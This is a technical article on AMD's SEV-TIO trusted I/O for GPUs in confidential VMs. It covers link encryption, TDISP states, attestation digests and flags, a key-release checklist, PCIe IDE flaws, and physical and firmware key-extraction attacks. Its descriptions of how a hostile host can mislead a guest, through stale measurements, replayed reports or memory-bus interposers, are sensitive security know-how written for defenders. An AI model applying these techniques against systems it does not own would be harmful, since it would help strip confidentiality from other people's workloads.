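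Switches on the path need the routing information in each packet's header, so a selective stream leaves it readable. An attacker who compromises a switch or attaches a probe to the board can see how much data moves, when, and in which direction, and may also see the memory addresses. The weights and prompts stay encrypted.

The protection ends at the two ports, so the data is plaintext again inside the processor package and inside the GPU.

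The encrypted streams belong to the device rather than to any one VM, and the operator's driver can also send traffic through them. An encrypted packet is therefore not automatically trusted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a marker in each packet, the T-bit, that signals trusted communication. The T-bit lets the ports distinguish a confidential VM's traffic from the driver's.

The order in which the two ports enable a stream can matter. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, explains that a stream starts out insecure and becomes secure once it has been configured and enabled. PCIe 7.0 forbids using a selective stream until both ports have enabled it. If the stream also covers configuration requests, the GPU's port must enable it first. AMD's Linux driver used the opposite order until Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel] crypto/ccp/tsm* posted a correction in May 2026.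 If a connection fails on an older kernel, the driver may be the cause and is worth ruling out before investigating the GPU.

### A server with eight GPUs

Suppose a server has eight GPUs that support all three protocols, with two GPUs and a network card behind each of four PCIe switches. This example is hypothetical because none of the AMD documents described above states that an eight-GPU Instinct board supports these protocols.

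Host software issues SNP_INIT_EX and TIO_INIT once each. It then issues TIO_DEV_CREATE for each of the server's eight GPUs, giving the GPU's address and the root port above it, and gets back a device context for each. Next, it runs TIO_DEV_CONNECT for each GPU, with a separate message loop for each run. These runs can overlap, so a slow GPU need not hold up the others. If every GPU uses only traffic class 0, the server has eight SPDM sessions and eight IDE streams. Using two traffic classes per GPU would double the streams to sixteen but leave the number of sessions at eight.

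Two GPUs share each switch, but their streams use different keys. The switch forwards both streams but cannot decrypt them. The network card cannot impersonate either GPU because it has no key.

The SEV firmware also leaves the operating system to choose an ID for each stream. AMD's driver originally used the stream's traffic class as its ID, so all eight streams in this example would have had ID 0, and the IDs of GPUs under the same root bridge would have clashed. Kardashevskiy, in *[PATCH kernel 2/2] crypto/ccp*, fixed this in January 2026. In the cover letter, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/2] crypto/ccp*, wrote that the bugs surfaced as AMD obtained more of these devices and tested several at once. The letter does not name the devices, so we can't tell from it whether they included Instinct GPUs.

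Suppose the sixth GPU has older firmware that hides its TDISP capability. Its connection fails with INVALID_CONFIG, but the other seven GPUs remain connected. The operator can use those seven for confidential VMs, update the sixth GPU's firmware and retry only that connection.

A customer who rents all eight GPUs has to check eight certificate chains, because authenticating one GPU does not authenticate the others. The eight IDE streams cover only traffic between the processor and the GPUs, so they do not protect the parts of a model that GPUs exchange over Infinity Fabric.

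### Flaws in the IDE specification

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and several vendors disclosed three flaws in the IDE specification, which four Intel employees had found. Because the flaws are in the specification, a port can comply with it and still be vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaws affect PCIe 5.0 and later, which includes the link the MI350 series uses.

These three vulnerabilities can let a port accept a genuine packet at the wrong time or for the wrong recipient, but none reveals a key or breaks AES-GCM. The effect listed for CVE-2025-9612 comes from CERT/CC, and the other two effects come from AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025).

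| Flaw | Guarantee that fails | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering | The receiver detects packets that arrive again or out of order | The receiver processes stale data |
| CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection | The answer to a read reaches only the context that asked for it | Data reaches the wrong security context |
| CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection | Writes from a device's previous use do not carry over into the next | An old write lands in a new user's context |

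For a GPU in a confidential VM, the first flaw mainly threatens integrity, because the model might compute on old data without any error appearing. The other two can also expose data, and the third matters most when a GPU passes from one customer to another. PCI-SIG warned that all three could let an adversary breach the isolation between trusted execution environments.

AMD rates each flaw low, at 1.8 out of 10. Other scores, on the older CVSS 3 scale, are higher. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 5.1 in *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and 6.5 in *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), both medium. Intel (2025) gives all three flaws 3.0.

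I would not read too much into the low scores. They are low partly because the attacker, which Intel calls a "system software adversary", needs high privileges on the machine. Someone with that access already controls an ordinary server, but SEV-TIO is supposed to keep out privileged host software. The scores are also low because the attacks are complex and the damage is assumed to be limited, so the flaws weaken the link protection without making it worthless.

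AMD believes the EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 series may be affected. The 9005 is the first series with Trusted I/O, so most SEV-TIO deployments would use hosts from these series. The bulletin does not mention the 9006 series or any Instinct GPU. CERT/CC lists AMD as affected by all three flaws but does not name products, so its notice does not show whether the GPUs are affected. An IDE link has one port on the host and another on the GPU, so a buyer should ask about both.

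PCI-SIG has drafted a change to the standard, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", for PCIe 6.5 and 7.1. Makers of PCIe 5 hardware can apply it too. CERT/CC expects both firmware and hardware updates and tells users to install what their suppliers provide. It also warns that operating systems and applications may not notice the faults directly, so a clean system log is weak evidence that none occurred.

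AMD's bulletin listed no mitigation. It promised more detail, but in June 2026 it still had only its original revision from December 2025. Intel published guidance for each flaw on the day of disclosure, and for CVE-2025-9614 it also recommended the first production release of its counterpart to SEV-TIO. Operators with EPYC 9005 hosts should ask AMD or the server maker for written confirmation of which BIOS or firmware version contains the corrections.

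Until then, disconnecting and reconnecting a GPU between customers would probably reduce exposure to CVE-2025-9614, because a new connection sets new keys. AMD has not published this as a mitigation. The operator also has to do it, so it would help against leftover traffic and careless management but not against a hostile host.

### Disconnecting a working GPU or a dead one

TIO_DEV_DISCONNECT reverses the connection. If any part of the GPU is still bound to a VM, the SEV firmware returns IN_USE. Otherwise, it disables the IDE streams, clears their keys on the processor side, and sends the GPU a final SPDM message to close the session. Host software relays this message, as it does all other SPDM messages.

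The disconnect command normally exchanges messages with the GPU, but a GPU that has crashed, lost power or left its slot cannot respond. The command's FORCE flag skips the exchange so that the disconnection can still succeed. If a VM was using the GPU, host software must first unbind the GPU from the VM with a separate command, which also has a FORCE flag. Neither command needs the guest's cooperation, so a hung VM cannot keep a GPU out of service.

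TIO_DEV_STATUS helps diagnose such a GPU because it reads only the firmware's record and sends nothing to the device. It shows whether the device is connected, needs to resynchronize or is in an error state, and which command is still pending. It also shows how many interfaces remain bound.

After disconnecting a device, host software can keep the device context for another connection or reclaim the context's memory with TIO_DEV_RECLAIM. It must disconnect every device before shutting down SEV-SNP. If even one GPU on the eight-GPU server is still connected, the shutdown command fails with RECLAIM_REQUIRED.

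A forced disconnection cleans up the host but does not show that the GPU has erased the guest's data. TDISP requires a device to erase that data before it returns to unlocked use, but a GPU that has stopped responding cannot confirm that it has done so. If the GPU held a customer's weights when it hung, the operator should reset it and confirm with AMD that the reset clears its memory before letting anyone else use it or removing it from the building.

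## Assigning the GPU to a VM and verifying it

After the GPU is connected, host software binds it to one confidential VM. The guest then examines evidence about the GPU before giving it access to private memory. Binding applies to a TDI, which can be a whole GPU or one of its virtual functions. The examples below assume a whole GPU.

The operator decides when each step happens and also delivers the evidence. A hostile operator could therefore change the GPU after the guest has checked it, or hand over evidence that describes another GPU or an earlier configuration. TDISP and the SEV firmware defend against each of these attacks, but some of these defences work only if the guest checks the right field.

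### The four TDISP states

Under TDISP, every TDI is in one of four states, and the GPU must enforce the limits of each. AMD's white paper shortens the state names CONFIG_UNLOCKED and CONFIG_LOCKED to Unlocked and Locked.

| State | What can happen | What the GPU must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | Host software configures the TDI freely, and an ordinary VM can use it | Access to a confidential VM's private memory |
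| CONFIG_LOCKED | The guest examines the configuration | DMA, normal use, and changes to security-relevant settings |
| RUN | The guest programs the GPU's registers, and the GPU performs DMA | Changes to security-relevant settings |
| ERROR | Host software unbinds the TDI to recover it | Further access to private memory |

A TDI normally goes from CONFIG_UNLOCKED to CONFIG_LOCKED to RUN. Host software requests each change from the ASP, which sends the request to the GPU over their SPDM session. Unbinding returns the TDI to CONFIG_UNLOCKED from any other state.

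The GPU moves a TDI to ERROR on its own when it detects a change that could endanger the guest's data. One example in the white paper is a change to a Base Address Register (BAR), which sets where a device's registers appear in memory. If the hypervisor rewrites a BAR during a training job, the guest's next register write could go to the wrong place. Under TDISP, the GPU moves the TDI to ERROR instead, so the job fails without leaking the weights. Manufacturers can define further error conditions.

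These limits hold only for a device that follows the standard. A program imitating a GPU can report any state, so the guest must also verify that the device is genuine.

### Creating and binding the TDI

Host software assigns the GPU in three steps, which AMD sets out in its firmware specification:

1. It issues TIO_TDI_CREATE and donates memory for the TDI context, the firmware's record of this interface. The command sends nothing to the GPU. If the interface already has a context, the firmware returns IN_USE.
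2. It maps the GPU's registers into the guest's private address space and puts those pages in the Pre-Guest state in the Reverse Map Table. The guest cannot use them until it has accepted them.
3. It issues TIO_TDI_BIND, which names the GPU, the VM and an ID that the guest will use for the GPU. The firmware has the GPU lock the TDI, fetches a report on the TDI's configuration and stores a digest of that report.

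The firmware rejects an ID that the same VM already uses for another TDI. Later, when the guest sends a message about a GPU, host software must tell the firmware which TDI context the message concerns. If it supplies the wrong one, the firmware sends the guest an error, so a guest that asks about one GPU cannot receive an answer about another.

TIO_TDI_BIND also carries four flags, and the guest can read all of them back later:

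- NO_FW_UPDATE forbids firmware updates while the TDI is locked.
- LOCK_MSIX locks the table that directs the GPU's interrupts.
- BIND_P2P would allow direct transfers between devices. It must be 0.
- ALL_REQUEST_REDIRECT must be 1. Some devices store address translations and send requests with the translated address, which a PCIe switch could forward straight to a neighbouring device. This flag makes such requests go through the processor's root complex.

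Revision 0.91 of the specification fixes BIND_P2P at 0, so two GPUs cannot send each other data directly over PCIe. This restricts models split across several GPUs.

Host software must unbind the GPU before it can remove the VM's record from the firmware with the SNP_DECOMMISSION command. If the GPU is still bound, the command fails with IN_USE.

### When the GPU enters RUN

In AMD's 2023 white paper, the TDI stays in CONFIG_LOCKED while the guest examines the evidence, and the ASP moves it to RUN only after the guest decides to trust it. In the 2025 specification, a single TIO_TDI_BIND command can instead move the TDI to RUN before the guest has seen any evidence. The host hardware then blocks the GPU from accessing private memory, and the guest from accessing the GPU's registers, until the guest consents.

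The older order is still possible. The STATE_TRANSITION bit controls whether the bind command continues to RUN (1) or stops at CONFIG_LOCKED (0). If it stops there, host software later issues the command again with the bit set to 1. Developers should avoid repeating the command with the bit at 0, because the specification's text treats this as an error while a table lists it as a move to RUN.

The Linux guest code that Kardashevskiy (2026), in *coco/sev-guest*, posted in February follows the older order. It implements three operations: lock, accept and unlock. An administrator inside the VM triggers lock and accept by writing to files:

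- **`tsm/lock`** asks the hypervisor to bind the GPU and stop at CONFIG_LOCKED. The guest then fetches the report on the TDI's configuration.
- **`tsm/accept`** asks the hypervisor to move the GPU to RUN. The guest then opens its private memory to the GPU and validates the GPU's registers.

The guest should check the evidence between the two writes. When the guest has finished with the GPU, unlock withdraws the GPU's access to private memory and sends the hypervisor a request to unbind it.

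The two orders should protect private memory about equally well. In both, the IOMMU blocks the GPU's access to it until the guest sends the ASP a message that the hypervisor cannot forge. The older order adds a second barrier because a genuine GPU does not perform DMA in CONFIG_LOCKED. This helps if the host hardware has a fault, but not against a fake GPU, which can perform DMA anyway.

The guest also has no trustworthy way to tell which order the host followed. The firmware's reply to the guest shows whether the TDI is bound, but not whether it is locked or running. In Kardashevskiy's patch, the guest gets the state from a value the hypervisor supplies. A hostile host could start the GPU early and report CONFIG_LOCKED, so a guest should not base any decision on the reported state.

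After the guest has approved the GPU, host software could unbind it, change its settings and bind it again before the guest opens its memory. To prevent this, AMD requires the guest to request the firmware's current information on the TDI before opening memory. The specification does not explain how the firmware enforces this rule, and it lists no status code for a violation.

Kardashevskiy's code requests this information once, during `lock`. When the TDI moves to RUN, the firmware fetches the configuration report again and replaces the stored digest, but the guest code doesn't request the new one. The locked settings should not have changed, but it would be safer for the guest to repeat the request after RUN and compare the digests before opening its memory. This takes one more message.

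### The evidence and its digests

The guest has three objects to check, and each answers a different question.

The certificate chain identifies the device and its manufacturer. The guest can check the signatures itself using a stored copy of the manufacturer's root certificate, or send the chain to a remote service for verification.

The measurements describe what the GPU is running. Besides firmware hashes, they can include lists of settings that affect security. The GPU's manufacturer decides what to measure, so a verifier needs AMD's documentation to interpret the values. AMD calls these measurements the "device attestation report", which is easy to confuse with the VM's attestation report.

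The interface report describes how host software has configured this TDI. It lists the GPU's register ranges and their security attributes. A guest can use it to detect ranges that are out of order, have gaps between them or lead to a different device.

Host software delivers all three objects and could alter them on the way. The guest detects this in four steps:

1. The SEV firmware obtains each object from the GPU over the SPDM session, computes its SHA-384 digest and keeps the digest in memory that host software cannot modify.
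2. Host software passes the objects themselves to the guest.
3. The guest sends the ASP a message called TIO_MSG_TDI_INFO_REQ, encrypted with a key that only the guest and the ASP hold. The reply contains the three digests and the flags from the bind command.
4. The guest hashes each object it received and compares the results.

Suppose the operator connects a GPU with outdated firmware and gives the guest a copy of a healthy GPU's measurements. The copy looks fine, but its digest doesn't match the one in the SEV firmware's reply, so the guest can reject the GPU.

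A mismatch can occur without an attack. The firmware keeps only the digest of the latest measurements, which apply to the whole device. If several VMs share a GPU, host software may fetch new measurements for one VM and replace the digest that another is about to check. The guest should request a new copy of the measurements before treating the mismatch as a failure.

Matching digests prove only that the guest has the same objects the firmware received. If host software impersonated a GPU during the connection, its fake certificates and measurements would still match. The guest can detect the impersonation only by checking whether the certificate chain leads to a root it trusts.

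The February Linux patch does not yet make these comparisons. It fetches only the interface report and copies the report's digest without comparing it to anything. In the series' cover letter, Kardashevskiy leaves certificates and measurements to a later phase. A script that writes to `tsm/lock` and then immediately to `tsm/accept` would therefore give a device that nobody has identified access to private memory.

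The gap is partly in the code that all processor makers share. *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*, slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, notes that this code still lacked device authentication and proposes adding it from another kernel project. Arm's developers go further in the *coco/TSM* patches (Kumar K.V, 2026), which propose guest code that compares the evidence from the host with digests from trusted firmware and enables DMA only if attestation succeeds. Until AMD's guest code does the same, customers have to add the checks themselves.

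### Stale measurements and late firmware updates

Even when the digests are correct, the operator can mislead the guest about the GPU's firmware in two ways, one before the TDI is locked and one after, and each has a flag that reveals it.

In the first trick, the operator starts the GPU with approved firmware and has the SEV firmware fetch the measurements. The operator then loads a vulnerable version, binds the GPU to the VM and delivers the earlier measurements. The digest matches because the SEV firmware has not fetched anything since. The guest can detect this by checking the flag MEAS_DIGEST_FRESH, which is 1 only if the SEV firmware retrieved the measurements after the bind, and would be 0 here. Host software should therefore issue TIO_DEV_MEASUREMENTS after binding, even if it already has measurements.

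In the second trick, the operator binds the GPU while it has approved firmware and fetches the measurements afterwards, so MEAS_DIGEST_FRESH is 1. The guest's checks pass and it starts work. The operator then installs vulnerable firmware on the GPU while the VM is using it. Setting NO_FW_UPDATE to 1 prevents this, because the GPU then rejects firmware updates while the TDI is locked. Host software chooses the flag's value, so the guest has to confirm that it is 1.

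The guest needs both flags to verify that the GPU had the measured firmware after it was locked, and that nobody can replace that firmware until host software unbinds the GPU.

The NO_FW_UPDATE flag blocks firmware updates to the entire device, so one VM with a single virtual function can prevent an update that every other tenant of the GPU needs. To install an urgent security fix, the operator has to unbind every TDI that has the flag set, which interrupts those customers' work.

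A third flag, MEAS_DIGEST_VALID, is 0 if host software has never fetched any measurements. In that case, the guest should ignore the measurement digest.

### The signed binding report

The firmware's replies to the guest convince only the guest, because nobody else holds the key that protects them. A remote party, such as a customer's own server, needs a signature. Host software can obtain one with the command TIO_TDI_DIGEST_REPORT, which works only while the GPU is bound. The resulting report contains:

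- the digests of the GPU's certificate, its measurements and its interface report
- a counter that the firmware raises each time it fetches the interface report
- the VM's REPORT_ID, a 256-bit identifier that also appears in the VM's own attestation report
- a signature made with the VCEK or VLEK, the same keys that sign the VM's attestation report

A remote verifier compares the REPORT_ID values in the two signed reports. If they match and both signatures are valid, the SEV firmware on an AMD processor has confirmed that it bound this GPU to this VM. Evidence from another customer's healthy GPU would fail this check because it would carry a different REPORT_ID.

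The report has no field for a random number from the verifier, so it does not show when the firmware made it. An operator could request a report, bind a different GPU to the same VM and keep presenting the old report, whose signature and REPORT_ID would still be valid. The counter does not prevent this, because it returns to 0 when host software unbinds the GPU, and the count then starts again from 1.

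There is also no field for MEAS_DIGEST_FRESH. A verifier with a copy of the interface report can read the NO_FW_UPDATE flag in it and check the copy against the report's digest, but it has to rely on the guest to know whether the measurements are fresh.

The guest can close both gaps through its ordinary attestation report, which has 64 bytes for guest-supplied data. The guest can fill these with a hash that covers the verifier's random number, the three digests and the flags it has just received from the firmware. The verifier then has a current, signed statement from the guest, which it can trust if the launch measurement shows that the guest is running software the customer approved.

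With that arrangement, the binding report is a useful second check but not strictly necessary. It matters more when the verifier does not want to rely on the guest's code to identify the GPU.

The preview specification has two ambiguities that developers will have to settle by testing. It describes the certificate digest in the binding report as covering only the last certificate, whereas the digest in the guest's reply covers the whole chain. It also gives opposite rules for which key signs by default when both are available. Host software can avoid the second problem by selecting a key explicitly.

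### Example: releasing the key to a model

Suppose a company stores its encrypted model weights in a cloud. It keeps the decryption key on its own server, which releases the key only to a VM that passes a list of checks.

The VM starts without secrets. It creates a key pair for an encrypted connection, binds the GPU and collects the evidence. After the server sends a random number, the VM requests an attestation report whose 64 bytes of guest-supplied data contain a hash of that number, the connection's public key, the three GPU digests and the flags. Including the public key proves to the server that the connection ends inside the attested VM. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes this method, called RA-TLS.

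The server then makes these checks:

| Check | Source | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The signature on the VM's report is valid and comes from an EPYC 9005 or later | VM's attestation report and AMD's certificates | A program imitates a confidential VM, or uses a key stolen from an older processor |
| 2. The SEV firmware is recent enough, and the VM's policy forbids debugging | VM's attestation report | The operator uses a known firmware flaw or a debugging command to read the VM |
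| 3. The launch measurement is the expected one | VM's attestation report | The operator starts a modified guest that skips the GPU checks |
| 4. The 64 bytes contain the expected hash | VM's attestation report | The operator replays an old report or intercepts the key |
| 5. The GPU's certificates lead to AMD's root and identify an approved model | Certificate chain and its digest | A program or another device poses as the GPU |
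| 6. The measurements match approved GPU firmware | Measurements and their digest | The operator loads old or altered firmware |
| 7. MEAS_DIGEST_FRESH is 1 | Firmware's reply to the guest | The operator changes the firmware after measuring it |
| 8. NO_FW_UPDATE is 1 | Firmware's reply to the guest | The operator changes the firmware after the check |
| 9. The register ranges match what the guest sees | Interface report and its digest | The operator connects the guest to the wrong registers |
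| 10. Both signed reports have the same REPORT_ID | Binding report and VM's attestation report | The operator presents a GPU bound to another VM |

Checks 7 to 9 depend on check 3. The server cannot read the firmware's reply to the guest or the guest's memory map, so it relies on the guest to report both accurately. If the launch measurement is wrong, the results of those checks cannot be trusted, even if they appear to pass.

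Suppose check 6 fails because the company no longer accepts the GPU's firmware version. The server keeps the key, so the weights remain encrypted. NO_FW_UPDATE is on, so the operator has to unbind the GPU before installing the new firmware. The operator then connects and binds the GPU again and fetches new measurements. The guest sends a second set of evidence, with a new random number from the server. If all ten checks pass, the guest receives the key, opens its private memory to the GPU, and decrypts the weights.

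The server checks the GPU only once. If the GPU later enters ERROR and the operator binds it again, the guest already has the key, and the server will not detect either event. The guest's software therefore has to repeat the GPU checks after every new binding.

### What a verifier needs from AMD

Checks 5 and 6 require information that only AMD can supply. The verifier needs the root certificate for Instinct GPUs, obtained from a source other than the cloud operator, and reference measurements, which are the values that each approved firmware version should produce. A list of revoked certificates would also help, in case someone extracts a GPU's private key.

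AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2023) describes the public service AMD runs to supply the certificates needed to check VCEK signatures. VCEK certificates identify EPYC processors, so they can't be used to authenticate a GPU.

It is unconfirmed whether AMD publishes a root certificate and reference measurements for Instinct GPUs. The SEV-TIO specification names neither and leaves the policy for checking evidence outside its scope. The MI350X and MI355X data sheets advertise DICE identity and attestation, which suggests that AMD issues certificates for those GPUs. AMD may publish the material elsewhere or supply it only to partners. A buyer should ask for both before planning a deployment, because even intact evidence can be impossible to judge without them.

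A company that owns its servers can partly work around this. It can record the certificates and measurements of each GPU in a machine it trusts, and later accept only those values. This detects a replaced GPU or changed firmware, but it does not confirm that AMD made the GPU. A cloud customer cannot safely do this, because the first set of values would come from the operator.

### Stolen attestation keys

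All of these checks depend on the key that signs the reports staying secret. In 2025, two groups of researchers disclosed attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the interposer in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment.

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. TEE.fail shows that an attacker can work out secrets by watching for repeated ciphertexts on the memory bus, without breaking the encryption.

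The attestation key they extracted belonged to Intel's technology. With it, they could sign false reports for unprotected VMs, even though the machine the key came from was fully updated. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software running inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors, the generation that includes the 9005 series. Ciphertext hiding did not stop them because it blocks host software but not a probe on the memory bus. They do not report extracting AMD's VCEK, so their attack does not show that someone can forge SEV-SNP reports or SEV-TIO binding reports.

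The attack is still a serious problem for the model owner in the example. An operator with an interposer could let the VM pass all ten checks legitimately, then try to recover the decryption key or the connection's private key from the VM's memory. PCIe link encryption does not help, because the attack targets different wires.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) confirms the attack but offers no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. A fix would probably need new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor's memory encryption engine would have to change, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

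*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a different attack that does affect AMD's attestation key, the VCEK. Using only software, researchers extracted the secret seed from which the VCEK is derived on EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors. They gained control of the ASP through a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, then read the seed through a weakness in the chip's fuse controller. An attacker with the seed could sign a report listing newer firmware than the machine is running.

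An attacker with a stolen Milan key could sign a false VM report and a matching binding report, even though Milan processors do not support SEV-TIO. These reports could fool the server in the example if it accepted a valid signature from any EPYC processor, so check 1 requires an EPYC 9005 or later.

An attacker with a working processor key would not need a GPU, because they could copy a genuine Instinct certificate chain and invent the measurements. The chain is not secret, since host software receives a copy at every connection. The SEV firmware does not request the GPU's signature when it fetches measurements, because the SPDM session already protects them, so a remote verifier receives only the processor's signature. A GPU signature over the verifier's random number would make forgery harder. AMD's data format has a type for signed measurements, but the current firmware interface does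 not request them.

For now, the main defence against physical attacks is knowing where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some deployments now verify a server's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. On AMD machines, a list of approved processors requires reports signed with the VCEK, because a VLEK certificate does not identify the chip. A customer who wants this protection should confirm that the cloud provider offers VCEK-signed reports and has not set the flag that blanks their signatures.

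## Giving the GPU access to private memory

After the guest accepts the evidence about the GPU, it must send separate messages to the SEV firmware to gain access to the GPU's registers and to give the GPU access to the VM's private memory. AMD requires the guest to encrypt these messages with VMPCK0, the message key for privilege level 0. If only a small security service running at level 0 has that key, the operating system must ask the service to send the messages.

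### Accepting the GPU's registers

The guest reads the Base Address Registers in the GPU's configuration space to find the GPU's MMIO ranges, which expose its registers and sometimes its memory. Host software emulates this space, so the guest has to compare the addresses with the interface report, whose digest it has already checked.

AMD's white paper names three bad mappings that this comparison can reveal:

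- **Wrong order.** The pages belong to the GPU, but the hypervisor has shuffled them. A driver that means to start a copy might change an unrelated setting instead.
- **Gaps.** Part of a range is missing, so some of the driver's writes do not reach the GPU.
- **Another device.** The addresses lead to different hardware, which then receives the driver's commands and any data sent with them.

The guest should also check each range's IS_NON_TEE_MEM attribute. If it is 0, the range can appear only in the guest's private memory. If it is 1, the range can also appear in shared memory, where host software can reach it. The attribute must therefore be 0 for any range that exposes GPU memory holding model weights. The guest can request a change through the firmware, which passes the request to the GPU, but the GPU may deny it. If the attribute remains 1 for a sensitive range, the guest should reject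 the GPU.

For ordinary memory, a guest sets the Validated bit in the Reverse Map Table (RMP) with the PVALIDATE instruction. On MMIO pages that instruction causes an exception, so the guest sends the message TIO_MSG_MMIO_VALIDATE_REQ instead. It gives the range's ID, the guest address, the number of 4 KB pages and the offset within the range. Before setting the bit, the firmware checks that:

- the TDI is bound to this guest
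- the interface report lists the range, and the offset matches
- every page is an I/O page assigned to this guest and locked against changes by the hypervisor
- the Validated bit has the same value on all the pages, unless the guest has told the firmware to ignore differences

The reply has a separate error code for most of these failures, including one for pages that do not map to the expected registers. If the checks pass, the firmware also ties the range to the TDI in hardware, so the driver's accesses travel in the correct encrypted stream.

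From then on, the Validated bit protects the registers against remapping, as it does private memory.

The firmware accepts only 4 KB pages for this operation, which could matter for a GPU that exposes all its memory. A 256 GB window has about 67 million such pages. That count fits in one message, but AMD does not state how long the operation takes.

### Opening private memory with the SDTE

To give the GPU access to private memory, the guest asks the ASP to write the GPU's Secure Device Table Entry (SDTE), the IOMMU's record of what a TDI may access. The guest sends the values for the entry in a TIO_MSG_SDTE_WRITE_REQ message. The hypervisor cannot write to the Secure Device Table.

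| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| V | 1 makes the entry valid and lets the TDI access private memory; 0 forbids it |
| IR and IW | Permit reads and writes |
| VMPL | Sets the privilege level that the RMP check applies to the TDI |
| VTOM_EN and VIRTUAL_TOM | Turn on and set an address that divides private from shared memory |

The VMPL field adds protection only if the guest uses more than one privilege level. Suppose the operating system runs at level 2, and a security service at level 0 keeps its keys in pages that level 2 cannot read. If the guest gives the GPU level 2, the GPU cannot read those keys either. Giving it level 0 would expose the keys to any fault in the GPU or its driver.

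A processor core uses the C-bit in the guest's page tables to determine whether a memory access is private. In the current preview, the IOMMU does not use guest page tables, so it relies on an address called VIRTUAL_TOM (vTOM, or "virtual top of memory") instead. If the guest sets vTOM to 1 TB, the IOMMU treats the GPU's accesses below 1 TB as private and those at or above 1 TB as shared. AMD does not specify what happens when vTOM is off.

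Developers should also test the entry's layout before relying on it. The preview's table marks bits 1 to 240 as reserved but also places IR and IW at bits 61 and 62. The firmware rejects any entry with nonzero reserved bits.

### One read, step by step

Suppose the guest holds a 4 KB page of the weights at guest address 32 GB. The hypervisor has placed that page at physical address 200 GB, and vTOM is 1 TB.

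1. The driver writes the guest address to the GPU's registers and starts the copy.
2. The GPU sends a read request over the encrypted link. The request carries the TDI's requester ID, the number that identifies it on the PCIe bus.
3. The IOMMU uses this ID to find the SDTE. The entry is valid, permits reads, and gives the VM and privilege level to which the TDI belongs.
4. The address is below vTOM, so the IOMMU treats the access as private.
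5. The IOMMU translates guest address 32 GB to physical address 200 GB with the host's page tables. The hypervisor controls these tables and could have changed them.
6. The IOMMU reads the RMP entry for the page at 200 GB. The entry must name this VM as the owner and 32 GB as the guest address, have its Validated bit set, and permit reads at the TDI's level.
7. The memory controller decrypts the page with the VM's key. The root port encrypts the data for the link, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

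The RMP lookup in step 6 prevents the hypervisor from exploiting its control over step 5. The lookup finds the wrong owner if the hypervisor redirects the read to another VM's page, and the wrong recorded guest address if it redirects the read to a different page of the same VM. Without this lookup, the hypervisor could, without being able to decrypt the weights, make the GPU read the wrong ones.

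### What the preview means for a GPU driver

In the 2023 design, the guest could give the IOMMU its own page tables for each TDI, which AMD calls guest paging. The guest also had to use a virtual IOMMU (vIOMMU), a direct interface to the IOMMU's command buffers and logs. When a guest revokes the GPU's access to a page, it has to be sure that the IOMMU discards its stored translation for that page. With a vIOMMU, the guest can issue the command to discard it directly, instead of relying on the hypervisor to relay a command that it could ignore.

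Revision 0.91 of the firmware specification supports binding only when guest paging is disabled. AMD plans to add guest paging in a later revision. Revision 0.91 also lists no command for binding a vIOMMU to a guest.

The lack of guest paging has several consequences for a driver:

- **The GPU can reach nearly everything.** The guest cannot limit the GPU to a few buffers through the IOMMU. Once V is 1, the GPU can access every private page that its privilege level permits, so a wrong address from the driver could overwrite the guest's kernel. The GPU's internal page tables can limit this, but they depend on the same driver.
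- **The driver has to handle scattered memory.** A buffer that looks continuous to an application may occupy thousands of separate guest pages. Without guest paging, the IOMMU cannot join them, so the driver has to list them or map them in the GPU's page tables.
- **The GPU cannot use an application's virtual addresses through the IOMMU.** Software that lets the processor and GPU share pointers this way needs another method.
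- **Shared buffers need care.** If the guest turns a page below vTOM into shared memory, the IOMMU still treats the GPU's access to it as private, and the RMP check should fail. Buffers that the GPU shares with host software therefore belong above vTOM.

A failed RMP check does more than cancel a single transfer. It can cut the VM off from several devices at once.

### When the GPU stops working

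A trusted GPU can stop working in two ways, and each needs a different repair. In the first, the GPU detects a danger to the guest's data and puts the TDI into the ERROR state. In the second, the GPU may be working correctly, but the IOMMU finds that the host's page tables or the RMP do not permit one of its requests. The processor's root complex, which connects a group of PCIe devices, then blocks all traffic between those devices and the VM. AMD calls this ASID fencing, after the address space ID that the hardware uses to identify a VM.

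| | ERROR state | ASID fence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The GPU detects a forbidden change or another dangerous condition | A request from a bound TDI causes a host page-table fault or an RMP violation |
| What stops | Access to private memory through that TDI | All I/O between the VM and that root complex |
| What the operator checks | TIO_TDI_STATUS, which asks the GPU for its state | TIO_ASID_FENCE_STATUS, which does not contact the GPU |
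| How to recover | Unbind the TDI and bind it again | Unbind the VM's TDIs, clear the fence and bind them again |

The fence blocks more than the failed request because a hostile host could otherwise remove a page briefly, causing one of the GPU's writes to be lost, and then restore it. The job would continue with a wrong result. AMD found a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-0029, in which a privileged attacker could selectively drop a guest's DMA writes. AMD (2026) rates its severity 1.8 out of 10 and has fixed it for the EPYC 9005 series.

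To the guest, a fenced GPU looks much like one that has been removed from its slot. The hardware silently drops every register write and returns all ones for every read. A driver waiting for a "copy finished" bit to become 1 would therefore conclude that the copy has finished and use a half-filled buffer. Drivers should treat a read of all ones as a sign of failure unless that value is valid for that register.

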